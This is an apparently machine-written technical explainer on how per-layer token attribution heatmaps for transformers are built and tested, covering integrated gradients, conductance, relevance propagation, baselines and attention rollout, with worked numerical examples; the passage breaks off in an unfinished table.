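# Layer-by-layer token attribution in transformers: how per-layer heatmaps are made, read and tested

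## What a per-layer heatmap shows

A per-layer heatmap is a grid of colours that shows an importance score for each token position in a text at each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the transformer processes them through a stack of layers. "Importance" can mean several different things, so heatmaps that look alike may show quite different quantities.

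The grid below is an invented example for a small four-layer model that labels the sentence "the film was good" as positive or negative. The model puts a special token, [CLS], in front of the sentence, which makes five positions. A real heatmap would use shades of colour instead of numbers.

| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
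| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| good | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Each row is a position in the sequence, labeled with its input token. Each column is a depth in the network, from layer 0 (the text before any layer has processed it) to layer 4 (the output of the last layer). Each cell gives the share of the "positive" score that depends on the model's representation at that position and depth, and each column adds up to 1.

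### Inside a layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Many published heatmaps are of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which forms the input vector at each position by adding three embeddings: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one for the text segment it belongs to (such as a question or the passage that should answer it). BERT-base, the smaller of the paper's two models, has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

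Every layer replaces the vector at each position with a new vector, called a hidden state. Each cell in the grid above reduces one hidden state to a single score.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. To update the vector at "film", it compares the query from "film" with the keys from all the positions "film" may draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values using those weights. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

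A residual connection adds the output of attention to its input vector instead of replacing that vector, and a second one does the same for the feed-forward network. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) treat the running sum at each position as a "residual stream" to which every layer contributes.

Normalisation rescales vectors to keep training stable, and its position in the layer affects how a layer's contribution can be measured. BERT and other early transformers normalise after each addition, whereas modern models normalise only the copy that goes into attention or the feed-forward network and leave the running sum unchanged. In modern models, a layer's contribution is the hidden state after it minus the hidden state before it, which is how *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines the term.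 In BERT, the same subtraction does not isolate the layer's contribution, because normalisation has also rescaled what earlier layers added.

### Where the output comes from

Most models compute their output from only some of the positions in the last column, called the readout positions. These differ between three common set-ups.

A BERT classifier predicts the label from only the final hidden state at [CLS], so the last column of the invented grid has 1.00 at [CLS] and zeros below. The final vectors at "film" and "good" may encode the sentence well, but they cannot affect the label because the model never uses them.

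In a BERT model that answers questions by marking a span of text, by contrast, every passage position is a readout position, so any passage token's cell in the last column can be bright. Devlin and colleagues trained such a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of a Wikipedia passage. The model learns a "start" vector and an "end" vector. It scores each position as the beginning of the answer by taking the dot product of the start vector and the final hidden state there, and uses the end vector in the same way to score each position as the last word.

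A decoder, which generates text one token at a time, predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and to positions on its left, while positions in BERT can attend to both sides. In a decoder, the vector at "film" can therefore contain information from "the" but not from "good", at any layer.

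### A row is a position, not a word

At layer 0, the row labeled "good" holds the embedding of the word "good". Above layer 0, the label refers only to the word's position in the input, because attention has added information from other positions and adds more at every layer.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base on 21,723 tokens from 408 examples in a paraphrase dataset. They computed how strongly a small change in each input vector would alter each hidden state, and converted these sensitivities into shares. A token's median share in the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one at 30% of positions.

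The labels still have some use. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from a hidden state, and it found the right one for 93% of tokens even at the last layer. The residual connections probably explain much of this, since they carry the old vector forward at each position. The test was fairly lenient, because the map had to pick the token out of the same input rather than the whole vocabulary, and the shares measure sensitivity rather than an amount of information. Still, the two results are compatible. The vector at "good" in layer 3 is probably enough to tell which word entered there, but a high score for that vector may be due to information from "film" or "was".

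Existing layer-wise attribution methods do not separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). A bright row for the last word of a prompt may therefore be partly due to its position.

### Attribution, baseline and faithfulness

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input or hidden state contributed to a chosen output. The output has to be a single number, such as the logit for "positive". Most methods also need a baseline, a reference vector or input that stands for "no information". If the logit is 3.1 for the real sentence and 0.4 for the baseline, the scores divide up the difference, 2.7. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or something made for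 the purpose, such as a paraphrase of the sentence. Different baselines can give different scores for the same model and sentence.

Their survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If two conflicting rankings are meant to measure the same thing, at most one can correctly describe what the model did, and readers can't tell which from the heatmaps alone.

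The invented grid looks right because "good", the word a person would pick out, scores highest at the start. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and they insist that researchers evaluate the two separately. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct answers, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

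For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter. Researchers can check this claim, for instance by erasing the highest-scoring parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and propose assessing how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and inputs. Evaluating faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

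### Four questions for one cell

Before asking whether a map is faithful, a reader needs to know what it claims. The published maps address four different questions.

**(a) How much does the output depend on this hidden state?** The invented grid shows this. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured it for a BERT model trained on SQuAD in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. They treated everything below a given layer as a black box that supplies vectors, then scored each vector's effect on the predicted answer with layer integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients between a baseline and the actual vector. A bright cell marks a vector that matters for the output, but it doesn't show which words shaped that vector.

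**(b) How much of this input token is in a given later hidden state?** The researcher picks a position, usually the readout position, and estimates how much of each input token has reached it at each layer. The calculation does not use the model's output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, drew grids of this kind for the [CLS] position with rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. *DePass* (2025) splits every hidden state into one vector per input token, and these vectors add up to the hidden state. The rows in such a map stand for input tokens at every layer, so the caution about row labels does not apply. But a token may have reached [CLS] without having any effect on the predicted label.

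**(c) How much does one layer move between positions?** The natural way to draw this is one square per layer, with sending positions on one side and receiving positions on the other. To fit it into a grid of positions by layers, you have to fix the receiving position or sum over it. Raw attention weights are the simplest score, but they leave out the residual connection and normalisation. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) includes both, and *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) also includes the feed-forward network. In the upper layers, each position already holds a mixture, so a bright cell from "film" to [CLS] in layer 3 shows a transfer between those two positions, but the information may have come from several words.

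**(d) How much of the prediction appears at this layer?** The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) instead computes the change in a token's probability from one chosen layer to the next. In the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", a small Llama model had about 0.96 of the probability of "capital" in place by layer 12, while 0.59 of the probability of the last piece of "Hanoi" appeared only at layer 16, the final layer. Each row in this map tracks a different prediction, unlike in a map of type (a), where all the rows concern the same output.

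| Question | Typical method | What a bright cell means |
|---|---|---|
| (a) How much does the output depend on this hidden state? | Layer integrated gradients | The vector at this position and depth has a large effect on the chosen output |
| (b) How much of this input token is in a given later hidden state? | Rollout, or splitting hidden states by token | Much of this word has reached the chosen position by this layer |
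| (c) How much does one layer move between positions? | Attention weights, or contributions within a layer | This layer transfers much from one position to another |
| (d) How much of the prediction appears at this layer? | Logit lens, or its changes between layers | The final output step can extract much of the prediction here (lens), or much more than at the previous layer (changes) |

Questions (a) and (d) are the easiest to confuse. Nguyen points out that the method ignores a hidden state's effects through the attention and feed-forward networks above it, and recommends a different method for measuring a layer's total effect. The vector at "good" in layer 1 could be essential to the label even if applying the output step directly to it would yield nothing.

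Two maps of one sentence can therefore differ and both be correct. In the last column of the invented grid, "good" scores zero because the classifier does not use that position. A map of type (b) for [CLS] might show "good" as the brightest row in the same column, because by then [CLS] contains information from that word. In a real example, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the missing verb at the end of a sentence should be singular or plural. One test sentence had the subject "article" and a distracting plural, "systems". The raw attention from [CLS], a map of type (c), was almost uniform above layer three. Rollout, computed from the same attention weights, gave relatively high scores to both nouns.

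### Which layer is layer 0?

Some differences between maps come only from how the layers are numbered. BERT-base has twelve layers but thirteen hidden states at each position, because the embeddings count as one. Ferrando and colleagues and Nguyen number the embeddings 0, as in the invented grid, so layer 1 is the output of the first layer. Abnar and Zuidema label their six layers 1 to 6 and draw no row for the embeddings. Ramnath and colleagues number BERT's twelve layers from 0 to 11, so their "layer 0" is the first layer after the embeddings. They describe the scores as belonging to the vectors that enter a layer, but their algorithm takes gradients with respect to the layer's own representation, so it is not entirely clear which of two neighbouring hidden states a column refers to. Suzuki and colleagues number the embeddings 0, but each of their maps describes a step from one hidden state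 to the next, so the map for layer 0 shows what the first layer does to the embeddings.

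## Scoring hidden states by their effect on the output

Researchers answer question (a), how much the output depends on each hidden state, by splitting the model at a given layer. The scores describe only the layers above the split, which turn the hidden states into the output.

Let F(x) be the output for the text x, H_l the set of hidden states after layer l, and h_l(t) the hidden state at position t. The part of the network above layer l is a function f_l that computes the output from H_l, so f_l(H_l) = F(x) at every layer. At layer 0, f_0 is the whole network above the embeddings. At the last layer, L, f_L is only the readout and, in many models, a final normalisation.

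The chosen output is usually a logit, but it can also be the difference between two logits, which shows why the model preferred one option to the other. For example, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the logits for two forms of a verb.

The methods below score every number in a hidden state, and the sum of these scores is the position's score. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, use this sum to keep the column total intact. Ramnath and colleagues instead took the length (norm) of the vector of scores, which makes every cell positive and hides whether a hidden state counted for or against the answer.

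### Gradient times activation

The gradient of the output with respect to a hidden state lists how fast the output would change if each number in that vector changed slightly. A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass computes the gradients, starting at the output and working down. Gradient times activation multiplies each number in the hidden state by its gradient and adds up the products:

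A_l(t) = h_l(t) · ∂f_l/∂h_l(t)

The backward pass computes the gradient at every layer on its way to the embeddings, so one forward and one backward pass are enough for the whole grid.

These scores are exact if the model is linear. For example, a two-layer linear model might have three positions, [CLS], "not" and "good", with a single number as the hidden state at each. The embeddings are 0, −3 and 1. Layer 1 adds the number at "not" to the number at "good", changing the latter from 1 to −2. Layer 2 adds the number at "good" to the number at [CLS], changing the latter from 0 to −2, which is the output. All other numbers stay the same.

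| Position | Layer 0: value | Layer 0: score | Layer 1: value | Layer 1: score | Layer 2: value | Layer 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| not | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| good | 1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | | −2 | | −2 | | −2 |

At layer 0, raising any of the three numbers by 1 would raise the output by 1, so every gradient is 1 and the scores equal the values. After layer 1, the position "not" still holds −3, but no later computation uses it, so its gradient and score are zero. After layer 2, only [CLS] affects the output.

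Every column adds up to −2, and each score equals the change in the output from setting the corresponding number to zero and rerunning the layers above. Yet the score for "good" goes from +1 to −2, and the score for "not" is zero in both later columns, because layer 1 copied the −3 from "not" to the third position. The −2 belongs to the vector at that position, which by then combines both words. Someone who reads the row as the word "good" would wrongly conclude that "good", rather than "not", made the sentence negative.

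A better attribution method wouldn't help here, because all the methods in this section give the same scores for this model when the baseline is zero. They differ only in how they treat nonlinear operations.

### Layer integrated gradients

Real layers are not linear, so the gradient at the actual hidden state can misstate that state's effect on the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) illustrates this with very small networks. Suppose the output is a hidden value y capped at 1, and y is 2. (The paper prints a maximum where its numbers require a minimum.) Raising y from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero. Gradient times activation can also overstate the effect. If the output is the amount by which y exceeds 1, and y is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but gradient times activation gives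 1.1.

Integrated gradients avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual vectors. Layer integrated gradients does this with the hidden states of one layer. With B_l as the set of baseline vectors and b_l(t) as the one at position t, the score is:

A_l(t) = (h_l(t) − b_l(t)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_l/∂h_l(t) dα, with the gradient taken at B_l + α(H_l − B_l)

In practice, a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

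1. Run the model on the text and store H_l.
2. Choose a baseline vector for each position.
3. For each k from 1 to m, put B_l + (k/m)(H_l − B_l) in place of the hidden states, run the layers above, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to these vectors.
4. Average the m gradients, multiply the average by h_l(t) − b_l(t) number by number, and add up the products for each position.
5. Compare the sum over all positions with F(x) − f_l(B_l). If the two differ much, m is too small.

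Step 5 works because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. This holds because all the hidden states move along the line together, and the small changes in the output along the way add up to the whole change. In the two small networks above, the method gives the correct scores, 1 and 0.1.

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores. A method that gave the whole −2 to [CLS] in every column of the "not good" grid would satisfy completeness but be wrong about the first two columns.

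Integration seems to improve the scores in practice, although the comparisons are not of per-layer heatmaps. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, scored the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then measured the probability of the correct next token with only the top-scoring tokens kept, and subtracted its probability with those tokens blanked out. On a set of factual sentences, gradient times input reached 8.69, hardly better than random scores at 8.56, and integrated gradients reached 14.57. On SQuAD, gradient times input reached 29.15 and integrated gradients 61.61. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores attention heads and feed-forward networks, and reports how well the top-scoring components reproduce the model's behaviour. The two methods performed almost equally on four grammar tasks. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient times input fell to 0.14,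 while integrated gradients stayed between 0.91 and 1.20.

### Layer conductance

The straight line in layer integrated gradients passes through hidden states that probably no text would produce. Conductance moves the input instead, and the model itself computes the hidden states along the way. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it for a single number y inside the network, with x as the actual input and x′ as a baseline input:

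Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

Both derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), and their product is the part of input i's effect on the output that goes through y. The cell's score is the sum of the conductances of all the numbers in h_l(t).

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that total conductance equals integrated gradients along the path that the hidden value takes as the input moves from x′ to x. You can therefore approximate it more simply by running the model on m inputs between x′ and x, multiplying the gradient at each hidden state by the change in that hidden state since the previous input, and adding up the results. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies such an approximation to the neurons of a transformer that judges how well documents match a search query.

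Conductance and layer integrated gradients can disagree even when they start and end at the same hidden states. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, one position holds x, another holds x², and the output is their product, which also rises from 0 to 1. Conductance gives 1/3 to the first position and 2/3 to the second, because x² changes most when x is already large. Layer integrated gradients follows a straight line between the same end points, so both values rise together and each position gets 1/2. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, the change in the output, so the sum check cannot show which is better.

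Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on the filters of an image classifier. They removed filters one at a time on 100 images and correlated the drop in the class score with each method's scores. Gradient times activation had the highest correlation, 0.92, against 0.79 for conductance. They point out that removing one filter is close to taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation. They also trained classifiers on only the five highest-scoring filters, and there conductance did best, with 68.85% accuracy against 56.94%. The network was convolutional, so neither result shows which method works better on transformer hidden states.

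### Relevance propagation at intermediate layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output logit among the numbers in the last layer, then divides each share, called relevance, among the numbers one step below, and so on down the network. It needs no baseline. Each position's score after layer l is the total relevance of the numbers in its hidden state at that layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, stopping at the encoder layer of interest.

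For a linear operation, each input gets a share proportional to what it contributed. If z_j is the sum of the terms z_i w_ij, the rule is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

A tiny constant added to z_j prevents division by zero. In the "not good" example, the position "good" has a relevance of −2 after layer 1, and its value of −2 is the sum of −3 from "not" and 1 from "good". So "not" gets (−3/−2) × −2 = −3, and "good" gets (1/−2) × −2 = +1. If every operation passes on all the relevance it receives, the total is the same at every layer and equals the logit. The LRP literature calls this conservation.

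Transformers contain several operations that the linear rule does not cover:

- **Activation functions** inside the feed-forward network have one input and one output, so the input simply gets all the relevance.
- **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat that divisor as a constant, which makes the operation linear.
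- **Attention** multiplies values by attention weights, and the weights themselves depend on the hidden states. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants too.

When the attention weights are frozen, all the relevance in an attention head passes through the values and none through the queries and keys. A hidden state that only affects where attention goes then scores zero, even if the output depends on it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half on to the queries and keys. Without this halving, plain gradient times activation would credit each factor with the whole product and count it twice.

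To reach the queries and keys, relevance has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. AttnLRP uses this rule, in which x_i is an attention score, s_i is the resulting weight and R_j is the relevance of weight j:

R(x_i) = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

This rule does not conserve relevance. When all N scores are zero, a softmax still gives each position a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues leave that part unassigned and argue that most rules that force conservation here can become numerically unstable. Jantsch and colleagues use the same approximation and acknowledge that it breaks completeness.

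Constant terms in the network, called biases, also absorb relevance. Arras and colleagues therefore suggest testing an implementation of ordinary LRP by setting all the biases to zero and checking that the relevance of the input tokens adds up to exactly the logit.

Software can compute LRP without applying these rules one by one. Ali and colleagues showed that their version of LRP equals gradient times input when the program stops gradients from flowing through the attention weights and the normalisation divisor. Arras and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for AttnLRP. A per-layer LRP map is therefore gradient times activation with a modified backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this form to propagate relevance from several targets at once. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, records a map and the total relevance at several depths in a single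 backward pass. It stops with an error if any input-dependent normalisation is left unmodified.

The drawback of these modifications is that the scores describe a partly linearised copy of the model, whereas ordinary gradients describe the model itself. LRP scores can also disagree with the effect of leaving out one token at a time, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines.

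### What a full grid costs

Layer integrated gradients needs the most computation of the four methods, because each layer has its own line between baseline and hidden states. A grid for L layers with m steps takes about L × m forward and backward passes. For BERT-base with 50 steps, as Ramnath and colleagues used, one sentence and one output take about 600 forward and 600 backward passes. The passes for layer l need to run only through the layers above it, which cuts the computation roughly in half.

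| Method | Baseline | Column total | Passes for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | None | No fixed total, unless the model is linear | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Layer integrated gradients | A set of hidden states for each layer | Output minus the output from those hidden states | About L × m of each |
| Layer conductance | One input | Output minus the output for that input | About m of each |
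| Relevance propagation | None | The logit, apart from what biases and (in AttnLRP) the softmax absorb | 1 forward, 1 modified backward |

Computing conductance along the path of the hidden states takes only about m passes, because each run yields the hidden states and gradients for every layer. Implementing the original formula directly takes more computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly.

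*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP software library LXT, states that the amount of computation is constant in the number of layers and that memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. "Constant" must refer to the number of passes, since each pass takes longer in a deeper model.

### Choosing a baseline for each layer

Ramnath and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline at every layer. This is easy to implement, but each column then measures a change from a different starting point. The scores for layer l add up to F(x) − f_l(0), where f_l(0) is the output when the layers above l receive only zeros. That output depends on the biases in those layers, so it changes with l.

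For example, suppose layer 1 of the "not good" model also adds a constant 1 at the position "good". The hidden state there and the output both become −1. If the embeddings are set to zero, the model outputs 1, so the scores at layer 0 add up to −1 − 1 = −2. If the hidden states after layer 1 or layer 2 are set to zero instead, the output is 0, because this also removes the constant. The scores at each of these layers therefore add up to −1. On a shared colour scale, the input would look twice as important as the hidden states above it, although all three columns describe the same computation.

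To avoid this, run a baseline input x′ through the model and use its hidden states as the baseline at each layer. The upper part of the model then finishes the computation for x′, so f_l(B_l) = F(x′) at every layer and each column adds up to F(x) − F(x′). In the modified example, an input of zeros produces a baseline of 1 at "good" after layer 1. The score there is −1 − 1 = −2, and each column again adds up to −2.

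Conductance has this property by definition, since it uses a single baseline input for the whole model. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this with the chain rule. The gradient of the output with respect to an input x_i is the sum of (∂F/∂y_j)(∂y_j/∂x_i) over all the numbers y_j in a layer. The conductances of the whole layer therefore add up to the same total as the integrated gradients of the inputs, which is F(x) − F(x′).

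The proof requires that the input affect the output only through the numbers being added. The hidden states at all positions after a complete layer meet this condition, but the outputs of the attention heads alone do not, because the residual connection carries information past them.

Nguyen describes conductance differently, writing that it gives each layer its own baseline and therefore does not sum to the total change in the prediction. That description of the baseline fits layer integrated gradients with zeros at each layer, but not the definition of conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Nguyen is right that the columns do not add up to the total change. Each column already accounts for all of it, so summing the columns of a grid with thirteen depths would count the same change thirteen times.

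Using one baseline input makes the column totals equal, but the choice of baseline still determines what is being compared. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest using zero vectors as the embeddings for text. In the original "not good" model, this compares the sentence with an input that has no words. If the baseline is the same sentence with only "not" set to zero, the output changes from 1 to −2 and every column adds up to −3. The word "good" then scores 0 at layer 0, because it is the same in both inputs, but the vector at its position scores −3 after layer 1. This second grid is better for measuring the effect of "not", while the first is better for dividing credit between the two words.

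The baseline can also affect how scores are divided within a layer. Suzuki and colleagues compared baselines for attention and for the feed-forward network in BERT-base, checking whether the combined scores for the two parts matched the scores for the whole layer. The choice of baseline for attention had the larger effect. Using the receiving token's vector as the baseline, rather than zeros, gave the best results. However, their scores describe transfers between positions, so this baseline may not be the best one for a map of effects on the output.

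### When the model normalises before the readout

Zero baselines cause a more serious problem in models that normalise the last hidden state just before computing the logits. Modern decoders generally do this. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector h by √(ε + v), where v is the average of its squared entries and ε is a tiny constant. Leaving out the learned scaling, the logit is then:

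f_L(h) = w · h / √(ε + v)

Here w is the readout vector for the chosen token. Doubling h doubles the numerator and almost exactly doubles the denominator, so the logit barely changes.

Gradient times activation, added up over a whole vector, measures how fast the output changes when the vector grows in proportion. For this function, the sum works out as:

h · ∂f_L/∂h = f_L(h) × ε / (ε + v)

With ε = 0.00001 and v = 1, the total is about 0.00001 times the logit. Individual entries of the vector can still have large scores, but they cancel when summed. The cell for the readout position in the last column is then almost blank, even though the whole output is computed from that hidden state.

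Integrating from zero has the same problem. The path from the zero vector to h changes only the vector's length, and the normalisation removes nearly all of that change. The logit rises from 0 to its final value almost entirely at the start of the path. With the same ε and v, it has reached 98.8% of its final value by α = 0.02. A 50-step sum that samples the end of each step takes its first sample there, so it recovers only about 3% of the change. Sampling the start of each step instead gives more than six times the correct total, because the gradient at zero is very large. Even with 1,000 steps, sampling the end of each step recovers only about 84%.

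Ali and colleagues reached the same factor from the other direction, by asking how much relevance survives when gradient times input passes down through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector before dividing. They found that the total below the normalisation equals the total above it multiplied by:

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

This equals ε / (ε + Var), and they call the effect a "relevance collapse". They also found that attention heads break conservation, because hidden states enter both the values and the attention weights.

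The collapse does not affect every column equally. In a modern decoder, rescaling the hidden states after an earlier layer changes their size relative to what the later layers add, which usually changes the output. The column total therefore need not be close to zero, but it does not equal the logit either. In a BERT classifier, the last column is unaffected because the final [CLS] vector does not go through another normalisation. The columns for the layers below are still affected, because BERT normalises after every addition and so the residual connections do not bypass normalisation.

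Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores matched the output poorly. For a model that classified handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. Their LRP rules brought the sum much closer to the output, and the small remaining differences were probably due to biases.

They then tested the ranking of the input tokens by starting from a sentence of "unknown" tokens, restoring the original words in order of their scores, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, random scores reached 0.664 and gradient times input 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, freezing only the normalisation divisor gave 0.907, and freezing both gave 0.908, so the normalisation rule accounted for nearly all of the improvement over gradient times input. Gradient times input was still far better than random,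 so its ranking of positions can be useful even when its total is meaningless. But a per-layer heatmap on a single colour scale depends on the totals as well as the ranking.

There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Score the vector after the final normalisation.** The readout is linear from there, so gradient times activation gives the logit exactly, apart from any bias. This repairs only the last column.
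- **Freeze the divisor**, as LRP does. This works at every layer, but the scores then leave out any effect that a hidden state has by changing the divisor.
- **Start from the hidden states of a baseline input.** Both ends of the path then usually have an ordinary length and differ mainly in direction, so the output changes more gradually along the way. Nguyen's method, which also integrates through the final normalisation, starts from the average hidden state over the sequence for its baseline.

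In a classifier or decoder with one readout position, the last column is a good check on the result because its correct values are known in advance. With a baseline input x′, the readout position should score F(x) − F(x′) and every other position should score zero.

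## Tracing hidden states back to the input tokens

The methods above score a hidden state by its effect on the output. Questions (b) and (c) concern how a hidden state was formed, regardless of how the model later uses it. Question (c) is how much information a single layer moves between positions. Question (b) is how much of an input token is in a later hidden state. Most methods answer (b) by combining the single-layer scores from all the layers below, so errors in those scores carry over into the whole map.

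### Raw attention maps

The simplest answer to question (c) is the grid of attention weights. Row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position, and each row adds up to 1. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one sentence produces 144 grids. Researchers often average the grids within each layer, then stack the readout position's row from each layer to get a map of positions by layers.

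The model computes these weights anyway, so the map takes almost no extra computation. To test whether it picks out the tokens that matter, Abnar and Zuidema used a method they call blank-out, replacing the tokens of a sentence one at a time with an "unknown" token and measuring how much the probability of the correct label changed. They ran it on 2,000 sentences with their six-layer verb-number model and compared the results with the attention from [CLS] using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the layers above.

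The probable reason is that only layer 1 draws on the embeddings themselves, while the layers above attend to mixtures.

### Different weights, same output

Attention weights have another problem in long texts. Brunner and colleagues proved that many different sets of weights can lead to exactly the same output. For a head in BERT-base, the argument goes as follows:

1. The head's update to a position is a weighted sum, Σ_j a_j t_j. Here a_j is the attention weight on position j, and t_j is the vector the head would add if all its attention went to position j.
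2. The head computes each t_j from a value vector of only 64 numbers. However many positions there are, the vectors t_j therefore span at most 64 dimensions.
3. With more than 64 positions, some of these vectors must be combinations of others. This means there are numbers n_j, not all zero, for which Σ_j n_j t_j = 0. The set of all such solutions is called the null space.
4. Adding n_j to each weight leaves the head's output unchanged, along with everything the model computes from it.
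5. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the numbers n_j must add up to 0. This is one more equation, and a solution is certain to exist from 66 positions upwards.
6. No new weight may be negative. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough multiple of the numbers n_j meets this condition too.

For example, suppose a head has three positions, and t is a single number at each, with values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, but position 2 appears to matter most under the first set and least under the second.

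Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that lies in the null space, and call what remains "effective attention". Effective attention can include negative weights. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, its correlation with raw attention fell as the texts got longer. Raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at [SEP], the token that marks the end of a segment, but the peak disappears in effective attention. A bright [SEP] row in a raw attention map may therefore have no effect on the output.

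The proof shows that nobody can recover the weights computed by the model from the head's output, and that part of the weights may have made no difference to that output. It does not show that the weights are wrong. It also does not guarantee these results for texts of 65 tokens or fewer, which include most single sentences.

### How far the tokens mix

Hidden Token Attribution, Brunner and colleagues' measure of mixing, avoids attention weights altogether. The share of input token i in the hidden state at position j after layer l is:

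c_l(i, j) = ‖∂h_l(j)/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_l(j)/∂x_k‖

The median shares given earlier use this measure. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share. By layer 6, another token had a larger share at 18% of positions.

Most of the mixing was local. The nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although tokens more than ten places away contributed a larger share in the deeper layers. The [CLS] position did not follow this pattern.

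Brunner and colleagues also tested how traces of the original token change with depth. Up to layer 4, a hidden state usually stayed closer to its own token's embedding than to any other in the sentence, so they could identify the token without training anything. After that, the success rate fell steadily. Their trained linear maps worked better on layers below the training layer than on layers above it, so the encoding of the token changes across layers. A map trained on layer 1 found fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, whereas one trained on layer 12 found 94% there and generally did even better on earlier layers.

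Because the shares come from gradients, a large embedding with a small gradient gets a low share even if removing it would change the hidden state greatly.

### Rollout and attention flow

Rollout estimates the mixing from attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer to get a matrix A_l, then average A_l with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual connection. They then multiply the matrices, starting from the bottom layer:

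Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

R_l = Â_l R_(l−1), with R_0 = I

Row i of R_l estimates how much of each input token is in the hidden state at position i after layer l. For example, take a text of three tokens and a model of two layers:

| Row | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
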